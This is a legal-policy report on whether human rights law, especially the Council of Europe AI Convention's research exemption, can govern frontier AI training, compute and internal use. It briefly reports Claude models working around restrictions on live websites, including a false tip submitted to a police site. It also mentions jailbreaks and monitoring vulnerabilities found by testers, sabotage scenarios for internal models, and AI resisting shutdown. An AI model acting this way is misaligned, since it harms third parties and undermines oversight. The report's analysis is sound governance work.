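# Whether human rights instruments can govern the development of frontier AI and its computing power

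## What human rights law does and what governing frontier AI would require

International human rights law is the body of treaties, declarations and court rulings on what states owe to the people under their authority. Most international texts on artificial intelligence (AI) build on it, including the first binding treaty on the subject, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law ("the Convention"). The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, drafted the Convention with the participation of the European Union, the United States, Japan, Canada and others, and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024.

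Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them using enormous computing power, and some researchers fear that such models could contribute to mass death or to humanity losing control of AI. Whether human rights instruments can govern the building of these models, as well as their use on people, depends partly on how human rights law works and partly on what companies do before they release a model.

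### Rights of people, duties of states

Individuals hold human rights, and states owe the corresponding duties. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 31* (2004) gives the standard account for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty the Committee monitors. Even when people exercise a right together, as with religion or association, the Covenant protects them as individuals.

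Lawyers divide a state's human rights duties into three types, and the University of Michigan's history of human rights standards finds a consensus on this division. A state must respect rights, so its police, for example, may not kill unlawfully. It must protect people from others, including companies, who would impair their rights. And it must fulfil rights by taking the steps needed to put them into practice, such as running courts and inspectorates. Duties to act, rather than to refrain from acting, are called positive obligations.

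The duty to protect matters most for frontier AI, because private companies make most of the decisions. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe this duty as "a standard of conduct", so a state is not answerable for everything a company does. A state breaches the duty by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse. The care expected is usually called due diligence, and the test is how the state behaved, whatever the outcome. Courts have built up case law under the right to life on how early the duty begins when a danger has not yet hurt anyone.

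Covenant duties bind states and have no "direct horizontal effect", in the UN Human Rights Committee's phrase, so one private party cannot simply invoke the treaty against another. Someone injured by a company normally sues under national law. The treaty requires each state to bring that law into line and to give victims an effective remedy, which may include compensation and, in some circumstances, interim measures to halt a continuing violation. The United Nations principles do address companies directly. Under them, a company should look for possible harm to people's rights as early as possible in any new activity, which on a natural reading includes a training run. But the principles create no new obligations in international law and leave a company's legal liability largely to national law. Human rights law therefore reaches an AI developer through the statutes that states pass to meet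 their treaty duties. It does little to bind the developer where the state has not joined the treaty or has passed a weak statute.

Under the Covenant, a state owes duties to people in its territory or subject to its jurisdiction. The Guiding Principles note that international law does not generally require or forbid states to regulate what their companies do abroad. A state plainly has authority over a data centre on its soil, but its duties to people abroad whom a model trained there might harm are far less settled.

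### Treaties, framework conventions and declarations

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that consent to it. Whether it is called an agreement, convention, charter or protocol hardly matters, because basically the same rules of international law apply to all of them, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. For most large treaties, a state must ratify as well as sign to give its consent. The European Union signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature and ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In mid-2026 the Council of Europe still listed the Union as the only party. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had signed but not ratified the Convention, so its provisions did not yet bind them.

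A framework convention is a treaty that states broad principles and leaves the detail to national law and later instruments. The ozone agreements are the usual model. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set general aims for protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added specific obligations under it. Broad principles are easier to agree on than specific obligations, but how much a framework convention achieves depends heavily on whether such obligations follow.

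A declaration is usually not binding. According to the United Nations guide, states often choose the word deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992. The Department of Justice Canada adds that states do not sign or ratify declarations. A declaration can still gain force over time, but slowly for a technology that changes within months. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began without binding effect, and some of its provisions may since have become customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as a matter of obligation.

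### How a company makes a frontier model

The work runs through five steps: acquiring chips, training, testing, internal use and release. In practice they overlap.

Developers need chips by the tens of thousands. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and that a Memphis cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI was the first to reach 100,000 of them, in July 2024. The risk at this step is indirect, because the stock of chips determines who can train the next model and how soon, and the same machines can afterwards run many copies of it. Much of the stock is outside the leading laboratories. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and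 that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

A model acquires its capabilities during training, when an algorithm feeds it vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Shorter phases of fine-tuning then shape its behaviour. A training run might produce a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, or one that pursues goals its developers never intended, and they may not know this when the run ends. The model can then also be stolen by copying its trained parameters (the "weights").

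Testing catches some of these problems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies then strengthened the safeguards. Tests can still miss dangerous problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence.

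Before releasing a model, or instead of releasing it, a company can use it internally, which the public rarely hears about. The internal version often differs from the public one, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). Companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them edit experimental code or launch training runs. A model with hidden faults could then do damage that outlasts it. Charnock and colleagues list manipulated safety research, exploitable holes in the company's code and poisoned training data for the next model. They also raise the risks of theft, misuse by insiders, the concentration of power in a laboratory, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. These are mostly scenarios, not recorded events. The weaknesses in oversight are better documented. A tester from the evaluation group METR spent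 three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) described the governance of internal use as apparently absent, though some newer laws have begun to address it.

Releasing a model gives strangers access to it, which raises familiar fears such as criminals automating cyberattacks or terrorists getting help with a pathogen. A company can limit the exposure by releasing the model gradually or keeping it on its own servers. If it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

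Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the catastrophic risk could stem largely from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run and whether to release a model. They regard the possibility of AI escaping human control as the more speculative part of the case.

### Measuring compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

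Training compute follows from two numbers: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, so four more. That makes six:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

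Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13):

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The formula is rough but good enough. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues put the gap at about 6%. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

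A second way to get the figure is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. An H100 peaks at close to 10^15 operations per second, and training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of that. At 40%, 50,000 H100s would need about ten weeks to perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A company can make both estimates before training starts, and an outsider with the right records can later check one against the other.

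A run of this size is large but not a record. The largest that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Compute is a crude measure of danger, though. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but advise against using it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs.

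Suppose, as a running example, that a private company trains exactly this model, running its chips for about ten weeks. Its staff then use the model for several months to write code, design experiments and speed up the company's AI research, including work on the successor, before the company releases it. Anthropic used its Mythos model in a similar way. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company reported that the model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that its staff became on average four times as productive with it. Anthropic also published test results before release, whereas the company in the example might publish nothing.

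### Six tests

No treaty or court has settled what "governing" the development of such a model would require. This report therefore uses its own six tests, each of which corresponds to a feature of the example.

1. Reach before release. The instrument has to apply while the company is acquiring chips, training, testing and using the model internally. Four of the five steps are over before the public is involved, and, as Kwon and Casper point out, what a company does internally shapes what it can release later.

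2. Hold on private developers. A company takes the decisions, so a duty that stops at the state changes nothing until the state turns it into law that binds the company.

3. A technical trigger. Something measurable must determine which models the rules cover, or a company cannot know in advance whether they apply to it. A compute threshold is the obvious candidate, though nobody agrees on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four name figures. Their outright bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four would prohibit the run in the example, and the other two would allow it under licensing or monitoring.

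4. Means of verification. Released products attract users, journalists and rival firms, who notice problems. Internal use attracts none of them, and a regulator without inspectors or access to records has only the company's word. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

5. Power to stop in time. Compensation is a remedy for an injury, and it is no use after mass death or a loss of control. Some authority must be able to halt a training run or suspend internal use, and in the example it has less than a year in which to do so.

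6. Coverage of the states where the compute is. A treaty binds only its parties, and AI compute is very unevenly spread. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at just 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An agreement without the United States would miss the largest site of all.

These tests are demanding, and an instrument that fails most of them may still protect people well against harm from AI in use. They are also not quite neutral, because testing whether an instrument applies to AI before release assumes that somebody should control its development.

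Four views compete on the question:

- Human rights treaties stop short of development (the Convention, for one, largely exempts research and development), and many who think so want a separate treaty for frontier AI.
- The right to life already obliges states to act against dangers of this kind.
- States and courts can extend the human rights instruments they already have to cover development.
- Development is the wrong thing to control, and the law should deal with how people use AI and the harm that results.

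## The view that human rights treaties stop short of development

On this view, human rights treaties protect people from what others do to them with AI but leave companies free to decide what to build. The best evidence for this is the Convention, which governments negotiated between 2022 and 2024, when frontier models were already well known. The governments could have included rules for training these models. If they chose not to, older treaties that never mention AI seem even less likely to govern its development.

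Much of this case comes from human rights lawyers. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, criticise the treaty for leaving gaps at the stages where companies create the technology. They want governments to close these gaps by applying the Convention to research as far as possible. Others read the treaty the same way and conclude that frontier AI needs a separate one. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds a broader disagreement among scholars, some of whom think human rights law is of little help against harm from AI, while others think it is well equipped.

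### What the Convention is for

Article 1 of the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature says that activities within the "lifecycle" of AI systems should be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The Explanatory Report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) narrows this aim considerably. Paragraph 12 says the drafters did not intend to regulate all aspects of those activities, or "artificial intelligence technologies as such". The treaty is about AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, because those subjects are the Council of Europe's business. The Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation, but lawyers may use it to help them read the treaty.

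Much of the argument depends on the words "as such". A rule about the technology as such might apply to every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whoever uses it and for whatever purpose, whereas a rule about interference with rights requires a link between the model and a person whose rights it affects. That link is obvious for an algorithm that decides welfare claims, but somebody has to argue for it in the case of the running example, a trillion-parameter model halfway through ten weeks of training.

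Nearly all the drafters' examples concern welfare. Paragraph 10 lists discrimination, gender inequality, damage to democratic processes, harm to dignity and autonomy, and repression by governments. Paragraph 18 adds settings such as credit decisions, recruitment, asylum and policing. The drafters also record that the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 inspired the negotiations. In it, governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The negotiators therefore knew of the danger, but they did not name mass death or loss of control among the risks. This omission is suggestive but not decisive, because the preamble encourages states to consider wider risks, including those to human health, and the drafters accept in paragraph 10 that AI will bring challenges they cannot yet foresee.

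The treaty also does not create new human rights. According to paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report, its purpose is to help states apply their existing obligations to AI. A duty to restrain the development of dangerous models would therefore have to come mainly from older law, most obviously the right to life.

Paragraph 38 might seem to make the duty stricter. The drafters describe the obligation to bring national law into line with human rights law as "an obligation of result", whereas the duty to protect people from private companies is usually one of due diligence. Stoyanova finds this confusing because harm often occurs without any state having broken human rights law, and courts ask what the state knew and what it could reasonably have done. She infers that the drafters were either unsure how demanding the obligations should be or could not agree.

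### Private companies and the exemptions

Article 3(1) of the Convention requires each state to "apply this Convention" to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, the state need only "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's main chapters, II to VI, to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

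The second option is very loose, since according to paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report the measures need not include new legislation and can even be voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet its duty regarding a frontier developer with a code of conduct that the developer is free to leave. Babická and Giacomin complain that neither document explains what the "other appropriate measures" are. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish clearly, but she thinks Article 3(1) gives states a positive obligation to regulate companies, which can include preventing harm before it happens.

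The Dutch Treaty Database records three declarations. Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, without qualification. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures. The European Union will apply the chapters, through its AI Act, to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, a list that does not include developing them. "Using" might still cover a company that uses its own model internally, and the AI Act has some rules for the developers of large models.

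Article 3 also removes three kinds of activity from the treaty, wholly or in part.

A state need not apply the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The drafters explain in paragraph 32 that this holds whether a ministry or a private laboratory carries them out. The activities must still comply with international human rights law, and the exception covers them only to the extent that they serve the security purpose. If a company builds one model for both an intelligence agency and ordinary customers, the treaty still applies to the civilian side. Babická and Giacomin nevertheless call this a blanket exemption and contrast it with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which usually asks whether a restriction on rights in the name of security is necessary and proportionate.

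National defence is outside the Convention altogether. The wording of this exclusion comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. Babická and Giacomin reply that human rights law does apply to defence, and that military technologies are often put to civilian use later. Both exceptions could be large for frontier AI. A government that regards the most capable models as strategic assets has an incentive to classify work on them as security or defence, and the Convention gives no outside body the power to overrule it.

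The exemption in Article 3(3) matters most here. It excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use" from the Convention, unless a developer carries out "testing or similar activities" in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights, so companies may build systems that violate rights by default. They also point out that the treaty does not explain how to identify potentially harmful testing.

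### Bans on uses, and no compute threshold

The strongest measure in the Convention is Article 16(4), which requires each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state only has to make the assessment, and it decides the outcome itself. Any moratorium would apply to a use of AI, such as scanning faces in a crowd. Article 16(4) does not require a state to consider banning a training run, although a state could ban one under its own law because Article 22 preserves its right to give wider protection.

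A similar difficulty affects risk assessment. States must adopt measures that take account of a system's "context and intended use" and the severity and probability of its effects. Intended use is a suitable test for a program that sorts job applications, but a frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never thought of. Severity is more promising, because mass death is extremely severe even if its probability is small, but the Convention does not say how to weigh such a risk.

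The treaty has no compute threshold or other technical measure of which models deserve special attention. It requires no licence for a training run and no inspection of laboratories or data centres. Instead, Article 26 requires each state to have independent oversight with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources", but lets the state choose those powers. The Explanatory Report comes closest to inspection in paragraph 109, which says that testing may include giving independent auditors access to "aspects" of a system. Paragraph 64 also suggests protecting whistleblowers in some cases.

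Oversight between states is even lighter. Each government reports on its own measures to the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations, and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. A state can also leave the Convention on three months' notice, a period only slightly longer than the training run in the example.

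### The text that points the other way

However, the drafters put development within the treaty's general scope before exempting much of it. They say in paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report that they aim to cover "any and all activities" from a system's design to its retirement, "no matter which actor is involved". Their examples include planning and design, data collection, testing, and development, "including model building", which, taken alone, would seem to cover training. They explain in paragraph 14 that covering the whole lifecycle allows the Convention to deal with future as well as current risks.

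The exemption in Article 3(3) is also limited. According to paragraph 33, it applies only if the system is not yet available for use and the testing and similar activities have no potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Otherwise, the work falls within the treaty's scope. Even exempt research should comply with existing human rights law, national law and professional standards.

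Paragraph 34 states that once a developer makes a system available, the system should "in principle" comply with the Convention, "including in regard to" its design and development. Article 16(2) of the Convention requires risk measures that apply throughout the lifecycle and include, where appropriate, testing before a system's first use. A company that expects to release a model therefore has a reason to test it and keep records from the beginning. Medicines law works similarly, since a manufacturer must be able to show how it developed and tested a drug to get permission to sell it.

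The research exemption does not affect two provisions. Article 13 calls on states to enable controlled environments in which developers can build and test AI under official supervision. Article 25(2) requires states to exchange useful information, as appropriate, about significant effects on human rights, including risks that "have arisen in research contexts". Both provisions apply to work done before release, but neither is strong. States are only "called upon" to enable supervised testing, and no company has to take part. In their commentary on Article 13, the drafters concede that some risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage", which is also what critics of the exemption argue.

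The preamble allows for further instruments under the Convention. An early version, the Council of Europe's Revised Zero Draft, referred to challenges in the "application" of AI "in specific sectors". The final preamble refers to issues anywhere in the AI lifecycle, so a later protocol could cover development.

### The example, step by step

Suppose the Convention is in force and the company in the running example is in Norway, which has made the most demanding of the three declarations. Suppose also that the company's work has no connection with security or defence. These assumptions favour the treaty as much as possible.

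The company first acquires 50,000 processors. A lawyer might read "planning and design" broadly enough to cover the purchase, but a processor is not an AI system, and buying processors to build an unreleased model looks like part of research and development. The treaty does not require Norway to ask what the processors are for.

Training is plainly both "model building", which makes it part of the lifecycle, and research and development on a system that nobody can yet use. The exemption therefore applies unless training counts as an activity similar to testing. The drafters list model building and testing as separate activities, which suggests that training does not count.

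The wording of Article 3(3) poses a further problem. Activities return to scope if the company carries them out "in such a way" that they could interfere with rights, which most naturally refers to how the company does the work. Training on stolen medical records might qualify because it affects patients' privacy. But the risk that the finished model might one day help someone make a biological weapon comes from the product, and a company could produce such a model even if it conducted the training properly. The Explanatory Report leaves out "in such a way" and makes the test whether the activities "pose a potential for interference". This wording allows a broader reading, under which a sufficiently dangerous training run is itself a potential interference. However, the report is commentary, and the treaty's own words should count for more.

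The Convention may well cover the company's tests of the model on members of the public or live computer systems, but it probably does not cover tests in a sealed environment. This distinction makes some sense, because sealed tests are safer. But it means that a company could discover an extremely dangerous ability during a sealed test and remain outside the treaty.

Internal use is the hardest stage to classify because the Convention does not define "made available for use". The company's staff use the model every day for months, so in ordinary English it has been made available to them. If that is right, the research exemption ends when internal use begins, and Norway must apply the chapters on risk management, documentation and oversight. The opposite reading relies on the drafters' list of activities, where "supply" appears next to "making the systems available for use", which suggests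 that both mean providing a system to someone else. The staff are also using the model to do research, which the exemption is supposed to protect.

The first reading seems better, because a powerful model that hundreds of engineers rely on is in use, and its effects do not depend on whether those engineers are customers. But this reading would still not bring the successor into scope, because the successor is unreleased research. The Conference of the Parties could easily settle much of the uncertainty by recommending an interpretation. According to the Explanatory Report, states should take such recommendations into account in good faith, although they are not binding.

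Once a model is released, the Convention applies in full and, in principle, also covers the model's design and development. By then, the training run will have ended months earlier and the model will already have helped build its successor. If the weights have been stolen, or the model has planted faults in the company's code, a finding that the company should have tested earlier is of limited use. If the company never releases the model, this backward-looking duty might never arise.

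The company could escape most of this by moving. In the European Union, the treaty would work through the AI Act. In the United States, it would not be binding, because the country has signed but not ratified it. Signing generally obliges a state not to defeat a treaty's purpose before deciding whether to ratify, a much weaker obligation than a duty to regulate companies.

### Two events in 2026

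Two events from the autumn of 2026 show how the research exemption might work in practice. Both concern American companies, so the Convention did not govern either, but they raise the question of what it would have required of a state bound by it.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, and The Business Times, in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026), covered a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to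 a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

The research exemption would not have protected that test, because Article 3(3) covers only systems not yet available and Haiku 4.5 was already on the market. If an unreleased model had done the same thing, the test would probably still have fallen within the Convention, because the company ran it with access to live websites. A false accusation of murder could lead police to question, search or arrest an innocent person, which would interfere with that person's rights. None of this happened here, but the Convention also refers to potential interference, so a state would not have to wait for an arrest before acting.

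This counts in the treaty's favour, but only to a limited extent, since only the internet connection brings the test into scope. Once a company disconnects its evaluations from the internet, as Anthropic did, they probably become exempt again, even though the model is just as inclined to work around restrictions as before. The Convention would deal with the accident but leave the developer to address the tendency behind it.

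The treaty is harder to apply to the other event. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

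A model can find a flaw in an encryption method by doing mathematics on the company's own machines, without the tests affecting anyone. Someone could then use the flaw to expose private messages or medical files. This work is exempt if the exception in Article 3(3) is about how a company conducts a test, but in scope if it is about what a test might lead to, because privacy is a human right and the potential to interfere with it is considerable. The treaty's wording favours the first, narrower reading. That result is awkward because the finding could affect far more people than a false tip on a police website.

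The duty to exchange information in Article 25(2) would still apply, because the exemption does not remove it and it covers risks that arise in research. A government that learned of such weaknesses would have to share useful information with the other parties "as appropriate". But it could easily avoid doing so by invoking the national security exception, since broken cryptography matters to intelligence services. A similar exchange took place without the treaty when the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record (December 2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

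### How drafting lowered the protection

The Convention's planned scope was broader at first. In 2019 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asked for a study of a possible legal framework for the "development, design and application" of AI, and the negotiating committee's later mandate also named development. Stoyanova compares the committee's published drafts and concludes that the concrete level of protection fell as the talks went on.

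The first text, the Zero Draft of June 2022, would have applied whether "public or private actors" carried out the activities. It used the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", which made it possible to regulate companies directly. It also gave specific rights to "AI subjects", the people a system affects, such as access to records and human review. The Consolidated Working Draft of July 2023 dropped all three terms, along with the direct regulation of companies and most of the specific rights.

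The negotiators had already weakened the provisions on bans. The Zero Draft set separate levels of risk and provided for full or partial bans where a risk was unacceptable. Stoyanova describes some of these as direct bans on systems, whereas Article 16(4) refers only to uses. The Zero Draft would also have given national supervisory authorities procedures that could end in a ban. By January 2023, the negotiators had removed the risk levels and the authorities' power to ban. In July, they changed "authorities" to "mechanisms". The draft of December 2023, which the Council of Europe (2023) published as the basis for the final reading, no longer referred to supervision.

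The treaty's coverage of development seems to have narrowed in a similar way. According to Babická and Giacomin, the original version expressly covered design and development, and the exemption for research departs from it. They also cite media reports that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to leave out the private sector, and say that the European Commission lobbied to exclude systems built exclusively for national security and defence. It is less clear who wanted the research exemption. The Council of Europe keeps the negotiating positions confidential, and its secretariat refused Stoyanova's 2025 request to see them.

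Stoyanova does not think every deletion weakened the treaty. Companies can avoid the AI Act's high-risk label by showing that a system performs only a "narrow procedural task" or does not materially influence a decision. The Convention has no such category, so companies cannot avoid its duties this way. Those duties are vaguer but apply more widely, and she expects the Convention's principles to help courts develop human rights law. This is a fair defence for systems that make decisions about people, but it is weaker for unreleased frontier models, because most of the work on them falls outside the Convention's scope.

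The Convention's research exemption is stronger evidence of what governments would agree to in 2024 than of what a human rights treaty can contain. The first draft was just as much a human rights instrument as the final text, and it had a wider scope. States had the chance to regulate development but drew back, probably in part to attract more signatures. An earlier feasibility study had proposed a framework convention as one option, and had listed among its advantages that states would be more willing to be bound by it.

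### Signatures and ratifications

The Convention is not yet in force, although several websites state that it is. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: fifteen members of the Council of Europe, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the European Union. By then only the Union had ratified it.

Under Article 30 of the Convention, five signatories must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Union counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Four more ratifications are needed. The treaty then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If four more signatories had ratified on 24 October 2026, the day after the database entry, the treaty could have entered into force on 1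 February 2027 at the earliest.

Five ratifications would also not bring in most of the world's frontier developers, since the five could be the European Union, Norway, Iceland, Andorra and San Marino. The United States would have to ratify separately, and could reserve the right to take on obligations only as far as the division of powers between its federal and state governments allows. China took no part in the negotiations. It can join only after the Convention enters into force, and only by an invitation that every existing party agrees to.

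### UNESCO and the United Nations

Global texts on AI have a wider reach but less legal force. UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It is based on human rights and dignity, and its definition of the AI lifecycle begins with research and includes design, development and financing. Unlike the Convention, it has no general exemption for unreleased systems, but states apply it voluntarily. Its firmest prohibitions concern uses of AI, such as social scoring and mass surveillance, and it addresses computing mainly in terms of energy consumption and other environmental effects.

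The UN General Assembly followed a similar pattern in March 2024 with *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It describes a lifecycle that starts before design, but it calls on states to refrain from or cease "the use" of systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A second resolution, in July 2024, focuses on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity.

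The *Global Digital Compact*, which UN member states adopted in September 2024, is also non-binding. It provides for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. These could inform governments about frontier risks, but neither can stop a training run. Member states also pledge to build capacity in high-performance computing in developing countries. That is a reasonable aim for countries with little computing power, but it does not limit how much compute a company may use.

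UNESCO's text shows that an instrument based on human rights can cover research and development. However, its member states agreed to that scope in a document that does not bind them or any AI company.

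## The view that the right to life already obliges states to act

If states already have a duty to restrain dangerous AI development, it has to come from law older than the Convention. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, find such a duty in the right to life. They are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and they argue as follows:

1. AI carries a risk of human extinction that is uncertain but greater than zero.
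2. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be grave and irreversible.
3. The right to life gives states positive obligations to prevent threats to life, including threats from private companies.
4. States must therefore regulate AI development now, by private developers as well as public ones.

Courts and UN bodies widely accept that states have positive obligations to protect life. The status of precaution is contested, especially outside environmental law, and experts disagree about the risk of extinction. Someone could accept all three premises and still doubt that states must regulate AI training, because a duty to address a danger does not by itself require that particular measure.

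### How much risk the law requires

Druzin and colleagues argue that a system more capable than people might pursue a badly specified goal and resist being switched off, and that humanity might get only one chance to prevent this. They do not claim that extinction is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They say these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but they also cite a second survey for that figure, so it is unclear whose estimate it is.

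The legal test must require more than a risk "greater than zero", because almost any new technology carries one. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has asked for "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019), its interpretation of the right to life, covers threats that are "reasonably foreseeable".

Frontier AI plausibly meets both standards. Governments that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration warned of catastrophic harm, so they can hardly say later that they did not foresee it. The argument does not depend on a risk of extinction, because the right to life protects individuals. A model that helped someone kill a thousand people with a pathogen would also threaten that right. This danger is easier to foresee than a loss of control over AI, and a lawyer would probably do better to start with it.

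### Precaution as a principle of law

The precautionary principle emerged in environmental law in the 1980s, after governments had learned that harm could become irreversible before it was proven. One of its most influential statements is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective action to protect the environment. This rules out one excuse for delay but doesn't specify what a state must do. The Declaration is not a treaty, although many environmental treaties contain similar language.

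Druzin and colleagues' argument depends on the precautionary principle applying outside environmental law. They point out that treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use it to protect health, and that a World Trade Organization agreement lets states take provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient. The European Union's General Court has extended the principle to public health and consumer safety. They also argue that the principle was always meant to protect people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns.

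They acknowledge the contrary authorities in footnotes. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body thought that, at least outside environmental law, the precautionary principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that, in general international law, it applies only to the environment.

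Later rulings give precaution more support but don't settle its legal status. In 2011 the law of the sea tribunal saw a trend towards making it customary law. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, and summaries of the opinion describe the principle differently. UNRIC's *Climate*, from a UN information office, reports that it "applies in full". ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), from a network of environmental lawyers, describes it as one of several guiding principles for interpretation. The layout of the opinion fits the lawyers' description better. The Court discusses the duty to prevent significant environmental harm under customary law, and puts precaution under a separate heading, "Other principles".

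On that reading, precaution helps lawyers interpret obligations that states have on other grounds. Druzin and colleagues claim more than this, but it may be enough for their argument. The right to life could oblige states to act, and precaution would then limit how much evidence of danger a state may demand before it does.

### Due diligence at sea

The law of the sea tribunal has gone furthest in combining precaution with due diligence. In a 2011 opinion on state-sponsored contractors that exploit the deep seabed, its Seabed Disputes Chamber said that the sponsoring state must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage when there are plausible indications of risk, even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. A state that disregards those risks breaches its duty. The tribunal reasoned similarly in a 2024 opinion about greenhouse gases that pollute the sea.

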